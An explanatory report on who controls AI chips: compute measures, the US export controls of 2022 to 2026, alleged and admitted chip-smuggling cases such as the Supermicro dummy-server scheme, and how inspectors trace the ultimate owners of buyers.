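# Who controls an AI chip: hidden ownership, offshore data centres and the tracing of computing power

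## What it means to control an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Nvidia, the American company that leads this market, sells the H100 and more powerful successors such as the B200. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a survey of how governments could use hardware to govern AI, limits the term to high-end data-centre chips, which excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers. The two are related, since graphics processing units (GPUs) were used to draw images on screens until researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010 to 2012. People in the industry still call AI chips "GPUs".

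Developers of the largest models now need many thousands of these chips at once, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted who may have them. Officials, sellers and researchers therefore want to know who controls a particular chip. The word "control" covers four separate facts: where the chip is, who owns it, who operates it and who uses it. Each can involve a different company in a different country.

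### Chips, servers and clusters

A chip is of no use on its own. A server maker mounts several chips, usually eight, in a server, which is a computer in a metal case with its own memory, network connections and cooling. Technicians stack the servers in racks and wire the racks together into a cluster. Sastry and colleagues call any amount of computing power a cluster if it can work as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. In practice, engineers put the parts in one building because long connections slow the work.

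AI chips usually cross borders inside servers, and US export rules take account of this. The October 2022 controls covered both advanced chips and the computers that contain them, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the office of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls.

The number of chips is a misleading measure of computing power, because some models are much more powerful than others. *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, instead counts in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers eight binary digits long, and "dense" means that the chip skips none of the calculations. By this measure,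 400 of Nvidia's older A100s equal 126 H100-equivalents, or about 0.3 each, while one B200 equals more than two. So 10,000 Nvidia chips could be about 3,000 H100-equivalents if they are A100s, or more than 20,000 if they are B200s.

US export rules use their own measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak rate of operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The rules multiply by bit length because a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. Otherwise, a seller could make the same chip look stronger or weaker by choosing the length.

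An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, and multiplying 2,000 by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of the TPP of each, according to the copy of the US regulations at CustomsMobile. A BIS rule of November 2026 has a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, which is equivalent to about 750 H100s, or 94 servers of eight. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total in January 2026 above 15 million H100-equivalents, so 750 H100s are about 1/20,000 of the total.

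Both units measure only peak arithmetic, leaving out memory, the speed of the links between chips, and whether the machines are switched on. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on sales to China, shows how much this can matter. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which come to only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That works out at about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, while actual H100s cost about $25,000 each in the same data. Part of the gap exists because Chinese buyers had few lawful alternatives, but the H20 also has ample fast memory, which suits it to running trained models. The units are good enough for adding up different kinds of chips, but are a rougher guide to what a buyer can do with them.

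### From the designer to the end user

Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the silicon, a packaging company joins the silicon to memory, and a server maker such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus builds the machine around the chip. A distributor may buy the server for resale. A freight forwarder ships it, and a bank may finance the purchase.

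The owner is the company that holds legal title. The data-centre operator supplies the building, electricity, cooling and guards. A cloud provider sells time on the machines over a network. The tenant is the customer that signs the contract for this time. The end user is whoever uses the computing power, which may be the tenant or someone who gets access through the tenant.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs AI chips, owns them, runs the data centres that house them and trains its own models there. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

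Sastry and colleagues point out that a handful of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. They add that large clusters are hard to hide, since they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and that computing power is easy to measure. Data and algorithms have none of these properties, because anyone can copy them. These are good reasons to think that somebody could count AI chips as they leave the factory, but weaker reasons to think that anybody could locate them three sales later. After the server maker, the chips go to many buyers and resellers, and the records of each sale stay with the parties to it. The forwarder knows a delivery address, the bank knows who paid, the operator knows which racks are full and the cloud provider knows which accounts log in, but nobody combines this information in the ordinary course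 of business.

American investigators have begun to approach all of them. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a law firm's guide for companies in the trade, warns that forwarders, banks and data-centre operators, as well as manufacturers and exporters, now risk enforcement action.

### One cluster, four countries

Suppose a cluster of 1,024 H100s, in 128 servers, stands in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. A Singapore company bought the servers and still owns them. It pays a Japanese firm to house and guard them and replace failed parts. It has rented the whole cluster for this year to a software company in Shenzhen, whose engineers log in from China to train a model.

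The cluster is in Malaysia, belongs to a company in Singapore, relies on Japanese staff day to day and does computing for a company in China. Nobody has lied, and both the Malaysian customs record and the server maker's invoice to the Singapore company are accurate, but neither document mentions Shenzhen.

This arrangement involves no smuggling. Epoch AI described this kind of offshore renting as generally permitted under US rules as of April 2026, subject to restrictions on certain end uses and screening against sanctions lists. The cluster totals about 16.4 million TPP, which is above the licence threshold in the November 2026 rule. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user other than the one declared or licensed. It would occur here if somebody shipped the servers to China while the paperwork still listed them in Johor.

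The four facts also change at different speeds. Moving 128 servers takes lorries and leaves empty racks behind, but title can pass with a signature. The tenant can change overnight with no visible difference inside the building.

There may also be another company behind each name. The Singapore owner could have an ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, in a fifth country. The Shenzhen company could rent through a subsidiary in Dublin, or pay a Dublin firm to train the model for it. Either way, the tenant on the contract is Irish and the end user is still in Shenzhen. The November 2026 rule addresses such arrangements. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule reaches customers that train or provide models on behalf of companies from restricted countries, meaning Macau or any country under a US arms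 embargo, which includes China.

Real arrangements in Malaysia have been about as complicated. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, and to other Chinese companies, some building directly and some renting from American clouds. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, called it a red flag that the Malaysian company YTL Power was hosting a large Nvidia cluster across the street from a building operated by GDS, a Chinese data-centre company. GDS's presence there may be a reason to ask questions, but it does not establish who uses the chips in either building.

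Researchers who count chips have to decide which of the four facts to track. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership and warns that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they train on. A reader who mistook it for a table of users would attribute most of OpenAI's computing power to the companies that rent chips to it. Epoch AI tracks use in a separate data set.

### The US controls since 2022

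BIS announced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and they restricted sales to China above all. A year later, in October 2023, it tightened them. The first version had taken into account how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia had answered with slower-linked versions for Chinese customers. BIS dropped that test in favour of performance density, which is processing performance relative to the size of the chip, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* recounts. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, while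 Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the older controls stayed in place. The government had meanwhile imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025. It lifted this in July, after which China restricted H20 imports itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS followed on 13 January 2026 with case-by-case review of such sales in place of a presumption of denial, and a day later Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on the same chips when they pass through the United States. Finally, on 19 November 2026, a rule on remote access took effect. It also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) "has never been enforced". (BIS documents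 of this period say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where others say AI, on presidential orders.)

Over these four years, BIS rules came to depend on more of the four facts. In 2022 an exporter mostly needed to know the destination. The 2023 rule also barred unlicensed shipments to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, so ownership began to matter wherever the chips were sent. Under the 2026 rule, an exporter also has to know about the users.

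The older export rules were unclear at best on whether they covered users who rented chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that the rules do not cover a company that only supplies computing capacity, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Many companies took this to mean that a Chinese firm could not buy the best chips but could rent them abroad. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a rule that nobody had been able to see, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". It would be wrong to treat every Chinese firm that rented chips in 2024 as an evader because of an interpretation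 that BIS published in 2026.

### Who needs the answers

Export-control officials cannot apply a rule to a company they cannot identify. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule on remote access is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

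Sellers need them because their liability often depends on what they knew. Under the November 2026 rule, if a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the exporter must resolve that red flag before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For some shipments, the seller must also file monthly reports naming the parties, their ultimate parents and any further end users.

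Host governments have their own reasons to track AI chips, since data centres draw on the local grid and a country known for lax controls may lose access to chips. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that the country's data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Days later BIS put Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil under a new licence requirement, citing the risk of diversion, and threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

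People who design agreements on AI itself, between governments or between companies, have the most demanding needs. If states agreed to limit the training of very large models, each would want to know how much computing power the others had, including in data centres abroad, and what they were doing with it. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips and required reports from cloud providers on large training runs, but neither idea is close to routine practice. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying a chip's location and mapping the supply chain among the unsolved problems.

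### Why holders keep quiet

Companies that don't disclose their chips usually have mundane reasons, but some conceal them because they obtained them unlawfully or would lose a licence if they answered truthfully.

The size of a company's computing cluster can reveal its plans. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments use public information about computing power to estimate what an AI developer can build now and later. A rival could do the same, so they list leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing AI through hardware. Cloud providers also worry that competitors could use a published list of tenants to poach customers. Tenants often require confidentiality in their contracts, and operators avoid advertising which building holds several hundred million dollars' worth of portable equipment, since it could be stolen.

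Even developers who give their models away say little about hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* searched the model descriptions, code pages and papers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform as of May 2026 for signs of the chips behind them, and found little disclosure. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has not stated in its model cards or technical reports that it trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, although the press widely reports that it does. Silence about hardware is not in itself evidence of smuggling, because much of the field is silent, including companies that face no restrictions.

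Government procedure allows this kind of secrecy. When BIS invited comments on its November 2026 rule, it told companies how to mark pages as business confidential and asked for a second version it could publish.

Ordinary privacy and deliberate evasion leave similar traces, which makes them hard for an inspector to tell apart. Morrison Foerster tells companies to look out for opaque ownership, customers without a business history, payments from someone other than the listed buyer, and newly formed companies that make large cross-border purchases. All of these appear in both smuggling cases and lawful projects. Developers commonly set up a new company for each data centre, because lenders want the servers and the debt in one place, separate from the parent's other business. Such a company has no history, and its parent may pay its bills. It may also have a deliberately forgettable name, so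 that landowners do not find out who is buying and raise their prices.

Asking a company privately for its ownership papers and customer list is a better way to tell whether it is guarding a trade secret or hiding a forbidden buyer than relying on its public silence. A company guarding a trade secret can usually show these documents to a supplier or an official under a promise of confidentiality, while one hiding a forbidden buyer has to refuse or forge them. The test is not conclusive, because a lawful operator may have promised its tenant not to disclose anything, and forged papers may be convincing.

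## How chips end up somewhere other than declared

Most of what is publicly known about diverted AI chips comes from American criminal cases. In nearly all of them, the first sale looked lawful. A server maker or distributor sold to a company in the United States, or in a country it could ship to without a licence, such as Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Somebody then sent the goods on to China. The lies were about who the buyer was and what would happen after delivery, so an inspector mostly finds signs of diversion in the buyer's finances, premises and paperwork.

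An indictment or a criminal complaint is only an accusation. A guilty plea establishes guilt only for the person who makes it. Some of the people named below deny the charges or have not yet answered them in court.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang managed sales in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

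According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers as if the company would use them itself. Many of the servers were assembled in the United States and shipped to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the buyer. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors call the buyer only "Company-1". According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, Bloomberg has identified it as OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposedly building AI infrastructure in Thailand.

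As the orders grew, Supermicro's own compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false lease agreements that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

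The Department of Justice alleges that the defendants set out thousands of dummies, non-working replicas of Supermicro servers, where the real ones were supposed to be stored. They allegedly put some of these in a rented warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and used them again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and putting them on the dummies and their boxes.

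A visitor could have exposed the replicas by choosing a few machines and switching them on, since a replica cannot run a program. Counting boxes and reading stickers would have turned up nothing wrong. Other warning signs were visible without a visit. Sales managers helped choose the auditor, though they had no good reason to be involved. The company had also bought billions of dollars' worth of AI servers but was keeping many of them in boxes. A buyer with real customers would have hurried to plug them in, because boxed servers earn nothing and lose value each time Nvidia releases a better chip.

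### What prosecutors have charged and what they have proven

The $2.5 billion that journalists usually cite for this case is the approximate value of the servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have not said that all of these servers went to China. They allege that "massive quantities" did over the whole scheme, but they give a value only for the American-assembled servers sent on between late April and mid-May 2025, which was at least about $510 million. The indictment therefore supports an estimate that at least a fifth of the purchases, by value, reached China, and it suggests that the true share was larger.

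The number of machines is even less clear. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which fits $510 million only if they cost more than half a million dollars each on average. The thousands of dummies suggest a higher number, although nobody has said that each dummy replaced one missing server.

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He did so under a deal with prosecutors, Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea makes it hard to argue that there was no scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw knew.

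Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reported that Liaw's trial would start on 2 November 2026. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the court has since moved it to March 2027, because Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might bear on Liaw's defence. Only Patel reports the new date, but it is consistent with Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, which still described the allegations as unproven in court after 13 November.

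Supermicro is not a defendant. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company called the alleged conduct a breach of its policies and said it was cooperating with the government. Constantin reports that in August the company added that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Two other governments have taken up the matter. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, and its Home Affairs Ministry has complained of limited cooperation from Supermicro. The company says it has been responsive. Taiwan has indicted nine people over smuggled Nvidia B300s, a newer chip than the B200. Tom's Hardware names the Chinese technology company Alibaba as the recipient of the servers that went through Thailand, which Alibaba denies.

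### The capacity test

Some US officials think Nvidia should have noticed a problem without anybody visiting a warehouse. According to Engadget, they argue that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run the servers it was buying. An inspector can apply the same check to any large buyer by multiplying the number of servers by the power each one draws, adding something for cooling, and comparing the result with the power the buyer has in its own buildings or under contract.

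The power needed to run OBON's servers can be estimated roughly from the $2.5 billion and the price of a server. In another smuggling case, prosecutors cite an order for 27 servers with H100 chips at about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers. Each server has eight H100s, which draw up to 700 watts each, or 5.6 kilowatts together. Ordinary processors, fans and network cards bring the server's total to about 10 kilowatts at full load. All the servers together would then draw about 89 megawatts, or about 107 megawatts if cooling and electrical losses add a fifth.

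The indictment also covers servers with B200s, which cost more and draw more power. If OBON had bought only these, at $500,000 and 14 kilowatts each, it would have had 5,000 servers needing 70 megawatts, or 84 with cooling. The estimate changes less than the assumptions do, because more expensive servers also use more power, and the officials' figure of 100 megawatts looks about right. By the same arithmetic, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks would have needed around 20 megawatts.

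Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, according to Engadget. OBON would have needed perhaps a third of that, and the industry would have known about a project that size. Engadget gives no figure for the power OBON did have, so that half of the comparison depends on what the officials said.

Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson called a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and added that a start-up can use servers as security to raise money for things such as data-centre space. Nobody has accused Nvidia of abetting smuggling, and Supermicro sold the servers in this case.

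Nvidia's reply is reasonable for a first order. Developers often order chips months before a building is ready, and a lender may want to see that the chips are coming. The reply is much less convincing for a company that had been taking deliveries since 2024 and still had its servers in a warehouse in August 2025. Each further delivery without a building and a grid connection makes the growth plan harder to believe. A seller could fill the first order and require proof that those servers are running before filling later ones.

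The alleged forgery of leases suggests that somebody at Supermicro asked where the servers would go and accepted the buyer's documents as the answer. The test is only as reliable as the figure for the buyer's capacity, which should come from a third party such as the landlord or the electricity company.

Even then, the test works only for big buyers. The 27 servers in the other case would need about a third of a megawatt, which many ordinary data centres could spare. A smuggler with a real but half-empty building would also pass until an inspector visited.

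The same comparison works for a whole region. Daniel Remler, who used to lead AI policy at the State Department, told Bloomberg that he had never had a straight answer on how Southeast Asia could absorb so many chips without serving customers in China. But those customers include Chinese companies that rent chips in Malaysia, and the region needs the electricity to run those chips. Imports point to diversion only if the region brings in more chips than its working data centres can run.

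### Front companies and false labels

Smugglers can also buy chips inside the United States, where a sale needs no export licence and the seller has less reason to ask questions. The main example is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that federal prosecutors in Houston made public on 8 December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei described the conviction as the first in an AI diversion case.

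Here too the headline figure is larger than the amount that reached China. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the network smuggled the full $160 million out of the country. But prosecutors estimate that only about $50 million worth of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, and Ganjei said officers had kept roughly another $100 million worth from leaving. The $50 million estimate is close to the $53 million that Hsu paid his supplier.

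Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began buying such chips, operating from a vacant office suite under a false address. Ganjei said that the company had virtually no assets and had received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China. One of these payments, which The Wire China traces in the court documents, was $1.5 million wired by a company called Fortune Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to the computer maker Lenovo as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s.

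An empty company is weak evidence, since lawful projects use them too. The matching payments are stronger evidence. When money arrives and the same amount leaves within two days, whoever sent it is probably the real buyer. A lawful parent company can be named in the sale documents, but Hsu's backers could not. Hao Global's bank could have seen both payments, while Lenovo would have seen only a deposit from a company in Texas.

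Customs officers had other clues, including the description "Computer Servers" in the paperwork for Hsu's first shipment and the shipment's route through Singapore to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped one of his later shipments in Atlanta.

Prosecutors separately charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing firm. Gong's associates allegedly bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, people who pose as the buyer for somebody else. Workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist, and the export papers listed generic computer parts. An undercover agent watched the relabelling at a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million there the next day. Yuan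 allegedly recruited people to inspect the mislabelled chips and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. The charges against both men were unproven when the Department of Justice announced them.

Relabelling chips with a made-up brand hides them from anyone who searches shipping records for "Nvidia". An inspector can still detect the relabelling by looking up the brand and finding no such manufacturer, or by opening the box, since a new sticker does not change the chip.

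Sellers have caught some front companies before anything shipped. In March 2026, prosecutors accused Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of trying to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, for $170 million. The men allegedly faked certificates that named the end users. One company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Gerut could not reach Zheng, Kelly did not respond, and English's lawyer declined to comment.

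According to The Daily Signal, the complaint credits Nvidia and Supermicro with alerting law enforcement. Supermicro therefore helped to expose one supposed Thai buyer and went on to sell $2.5 billion worth of servers to another. Zheng and his partners were outsiders with forged papers. If the New York indictment is right, Company-1 fared better because a co-founder of Supermicro was vouching for it. A compliance team needs to be able to keep a hold in place when a senior colleague wants it lifted.

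### When shipping companies pay for the servers

The 27 servers used in the calculation above come from the case against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a company near Los Angeles. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money. An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment, and the court documents available at the time listed no lawyer for him (*California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, 2026).

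Prosecutors allege that in 2023 and 2024 Lui gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, and had freight forwarders send the servers on to China. A packing list shows the 27 servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian official by email soon afterwards that all 27 had gone to China.

If the indictment is accurate, an official in the transit country had written information about where the servers were going soon after they arrived, but an American export officer would have had to know whom to ask for it.

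The payments were another sign. Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). A shipping company normally charges a fee to move other people's goods. When it also pays for the goods, it has become the buyer or is passing on the buyer's money, and the end user named on the form has paid nothing. This can be innocent, since some logistics firms finance their clients' purchases, but such a firm should be able to name the client.

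### Traces in public records

Investigators outside government cannot read bank records or private email, but some diverted chips show up in documents that anyone can obtain. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate registers. (The corporate registers led it to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.)

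In the Chinese records, C4ADS found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Companies without the usual credentials supplied the chips as small items in contracts worth millions. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. Government ties are normal for a public university, but military research is among the uses the American controls are meant to prevent. An inspector would recognise this pattern from a restricted model number deep in an equipment list and a supplier that is not established in the trade.

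In the trade data, the group identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one H100 server. The onward shipments are suspicious because a country that imports servers for its own data centres has little reason to re-export them while they are new.

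Both findings are somewhat uncertain. C4ADS writes that the chips "likely" reach Chinese users by these routes. A purchase record does not show when a chip entered China, and some chips sold there in 2025 may have arrived before the controls took effect.

The two sums come to $15.1 million, about 3 per cent of what prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of the Supermicro case. Smuggling by these routes could be larger than those sums suggest, because the records are incomplete. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and its Chinese records cover about six months. Unlike public universities, private companies do not have to publish their purchases, and they buy most of the computing power for large AI models. Trade data miss any shipment whose papers say "computer parts", and Hsu used false descriptions, as did Gong's alleged network. C4ADS's list of three transit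 countries also leaves out Thailand, the declared destination in the largest case so far.

Researchers also can't use these counts to estimate a total, because nobody knows what share of diverted chips leaves a readable record. If the share is one-tenth by value, the $13.4 million in shipments implies a total of $134 million; if it is one-thousandth, the total is $13.4 billion. The share probably also changes over time, since smugglers who learn that researchers read customs data have good reason to stop writing "H100" on the form. A fall in the counts could therefore mean less smuggling, or only a change in how smugglers describe the goods.

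## Tracing a buyer to its ultimate owner

A seller can know a buyer's real name and address without knowing who ultimately owns it. RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose, California, is one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", which gives it priority in buying the most advanced chips. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026). The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing. US export rules use several tests of ownership, and whether RiCloud AI counts as American or Chinese depends on which test is applied.

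### From the register to the owner

An exporter or investigator usually starts with the company register in the place where the buyer was formed. The register gives the legal name, the registered address, the date of formation and, in most places, the directors. The date is sometimes the most useful of these, though a recent one is only a reason to look further. Morrison Foerster describes the charges against two people behind ALX Solutions, a Californian company formed 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips they allegedly sent to China. RiCloud AI was about ten weeks old when it became an Nvidia partner in December 2025. In another case, prosecutors allege that Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip trade, ordered AI chips and that its operators faked contracts with users in Malaysia and Thailand.

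The next step is to find the shareholders. In Singapore, anyone can buy a register extract that lists a private company's shareholders. California's public filings name a corporation's officers and directors but not its owners, so an investigator has to look elsewhere, for instance in court papers or a parent company's accounts. Yuxing is easier to research than most parent companies because it is listed in Hong Kong. Listed companies there must publish accounts, and anyone who holds 5 per cent or more of the voting shares must disclose the stake.

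If a shareholder is itself a company, the investigator repeats the search on that company, and so on up to the ultimate parent. Many searches stop sooner, at a holding company in an offshore jurisdiction that does not publish the names of companies' shareholders.

The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the last company in the chain. Their name may appear nowhere in the chain, because a shareholder can hold shares for somebody else under a private agreement. Governments have tried to deal with this by making companies report who really owns them. Under Singapore's Companies Act, a company must identify its controllers, meaning anyone who has more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or has significant influence in some other way. The company files their names with the national registrar, in a register that police and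 regulators can read but the public cannot.

The United States planned a similar closed register under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States and kept the reporting requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there. RiCloud AI, founded that autumn, therefore did not have to report a beneficial owner to the register.

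An exporter cannot look up the controllers of a Singaporean customer, but it can ask the customer for a copy of what it filed. The customer already has the document, so it would need to explain a refusal. But the document may not name the owners. If four partners each hold a quarter of the shares, none of them holds "more than 25 per cent", and if none has control in another way, the company records its senior managers instead. Professional researchers also have difficulty identifying owners. After tracing Megaspeed's corporate records, C4ADS concluded only that the company's ultimate beneficial owners "may" have ties to China.

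### Directors and money

Directors can connect companies that have no shareholders in common. In 2026 RiCloud AI agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company known mainly for selling whisky. Agencia's chairman, Li Qiang, is also the chairman of Yuxing. The deal was worth $120 million, or $400,000 a server, which is nearly 200 times Agencia's 2025 net income of $609,000 in total. CBS News reports that Agencia has made data-centre commitments of between $488 million and $598 million this year, after Li became chairman.

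According to that account, the same man chairs Agencia and the parent company of its supplier, RiCloud AI, so anyone checking Agencia should not treat the two companies as unrelated. The lease may still be an ordinary business deal. Agencia did not respond to CBS News, but it had announced in February that it was looking for opportunities outside whisky. Its profits are too small to fund such a lease without somebody else's money or credit, and a seller can reasonably ask who is providing it.

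The directors' careers are weaker evidence. Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from the Chinese military's People's Liberation Army Command College. Li used to chair Global Switch, a data-centre operator that Australia's Department of Defence dropped in June 2024 over national security concerns. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners With Access to Its Most Advanced* (2026) points out that the Australian decision does not establish wrongdoing by Yuxing or RiCloud AI. The decision might justify a closer look at who will use the servers, but it does not identify them. A director named in a register may also be a nominee, who acts on another person's instructions. Singapore makes companies record whom their nominees act for, but the public cannot look up the names.

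Payments can reveal a backer who does not appear in any register. In the ALX case, prosecutors say about $1 million came from a company in China, and further sums from elsewhere in mainland China and Hong Kong, although the listed end users should have been paying. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, in which officials visit to confirm that the goods are at the location given in the paperwork.

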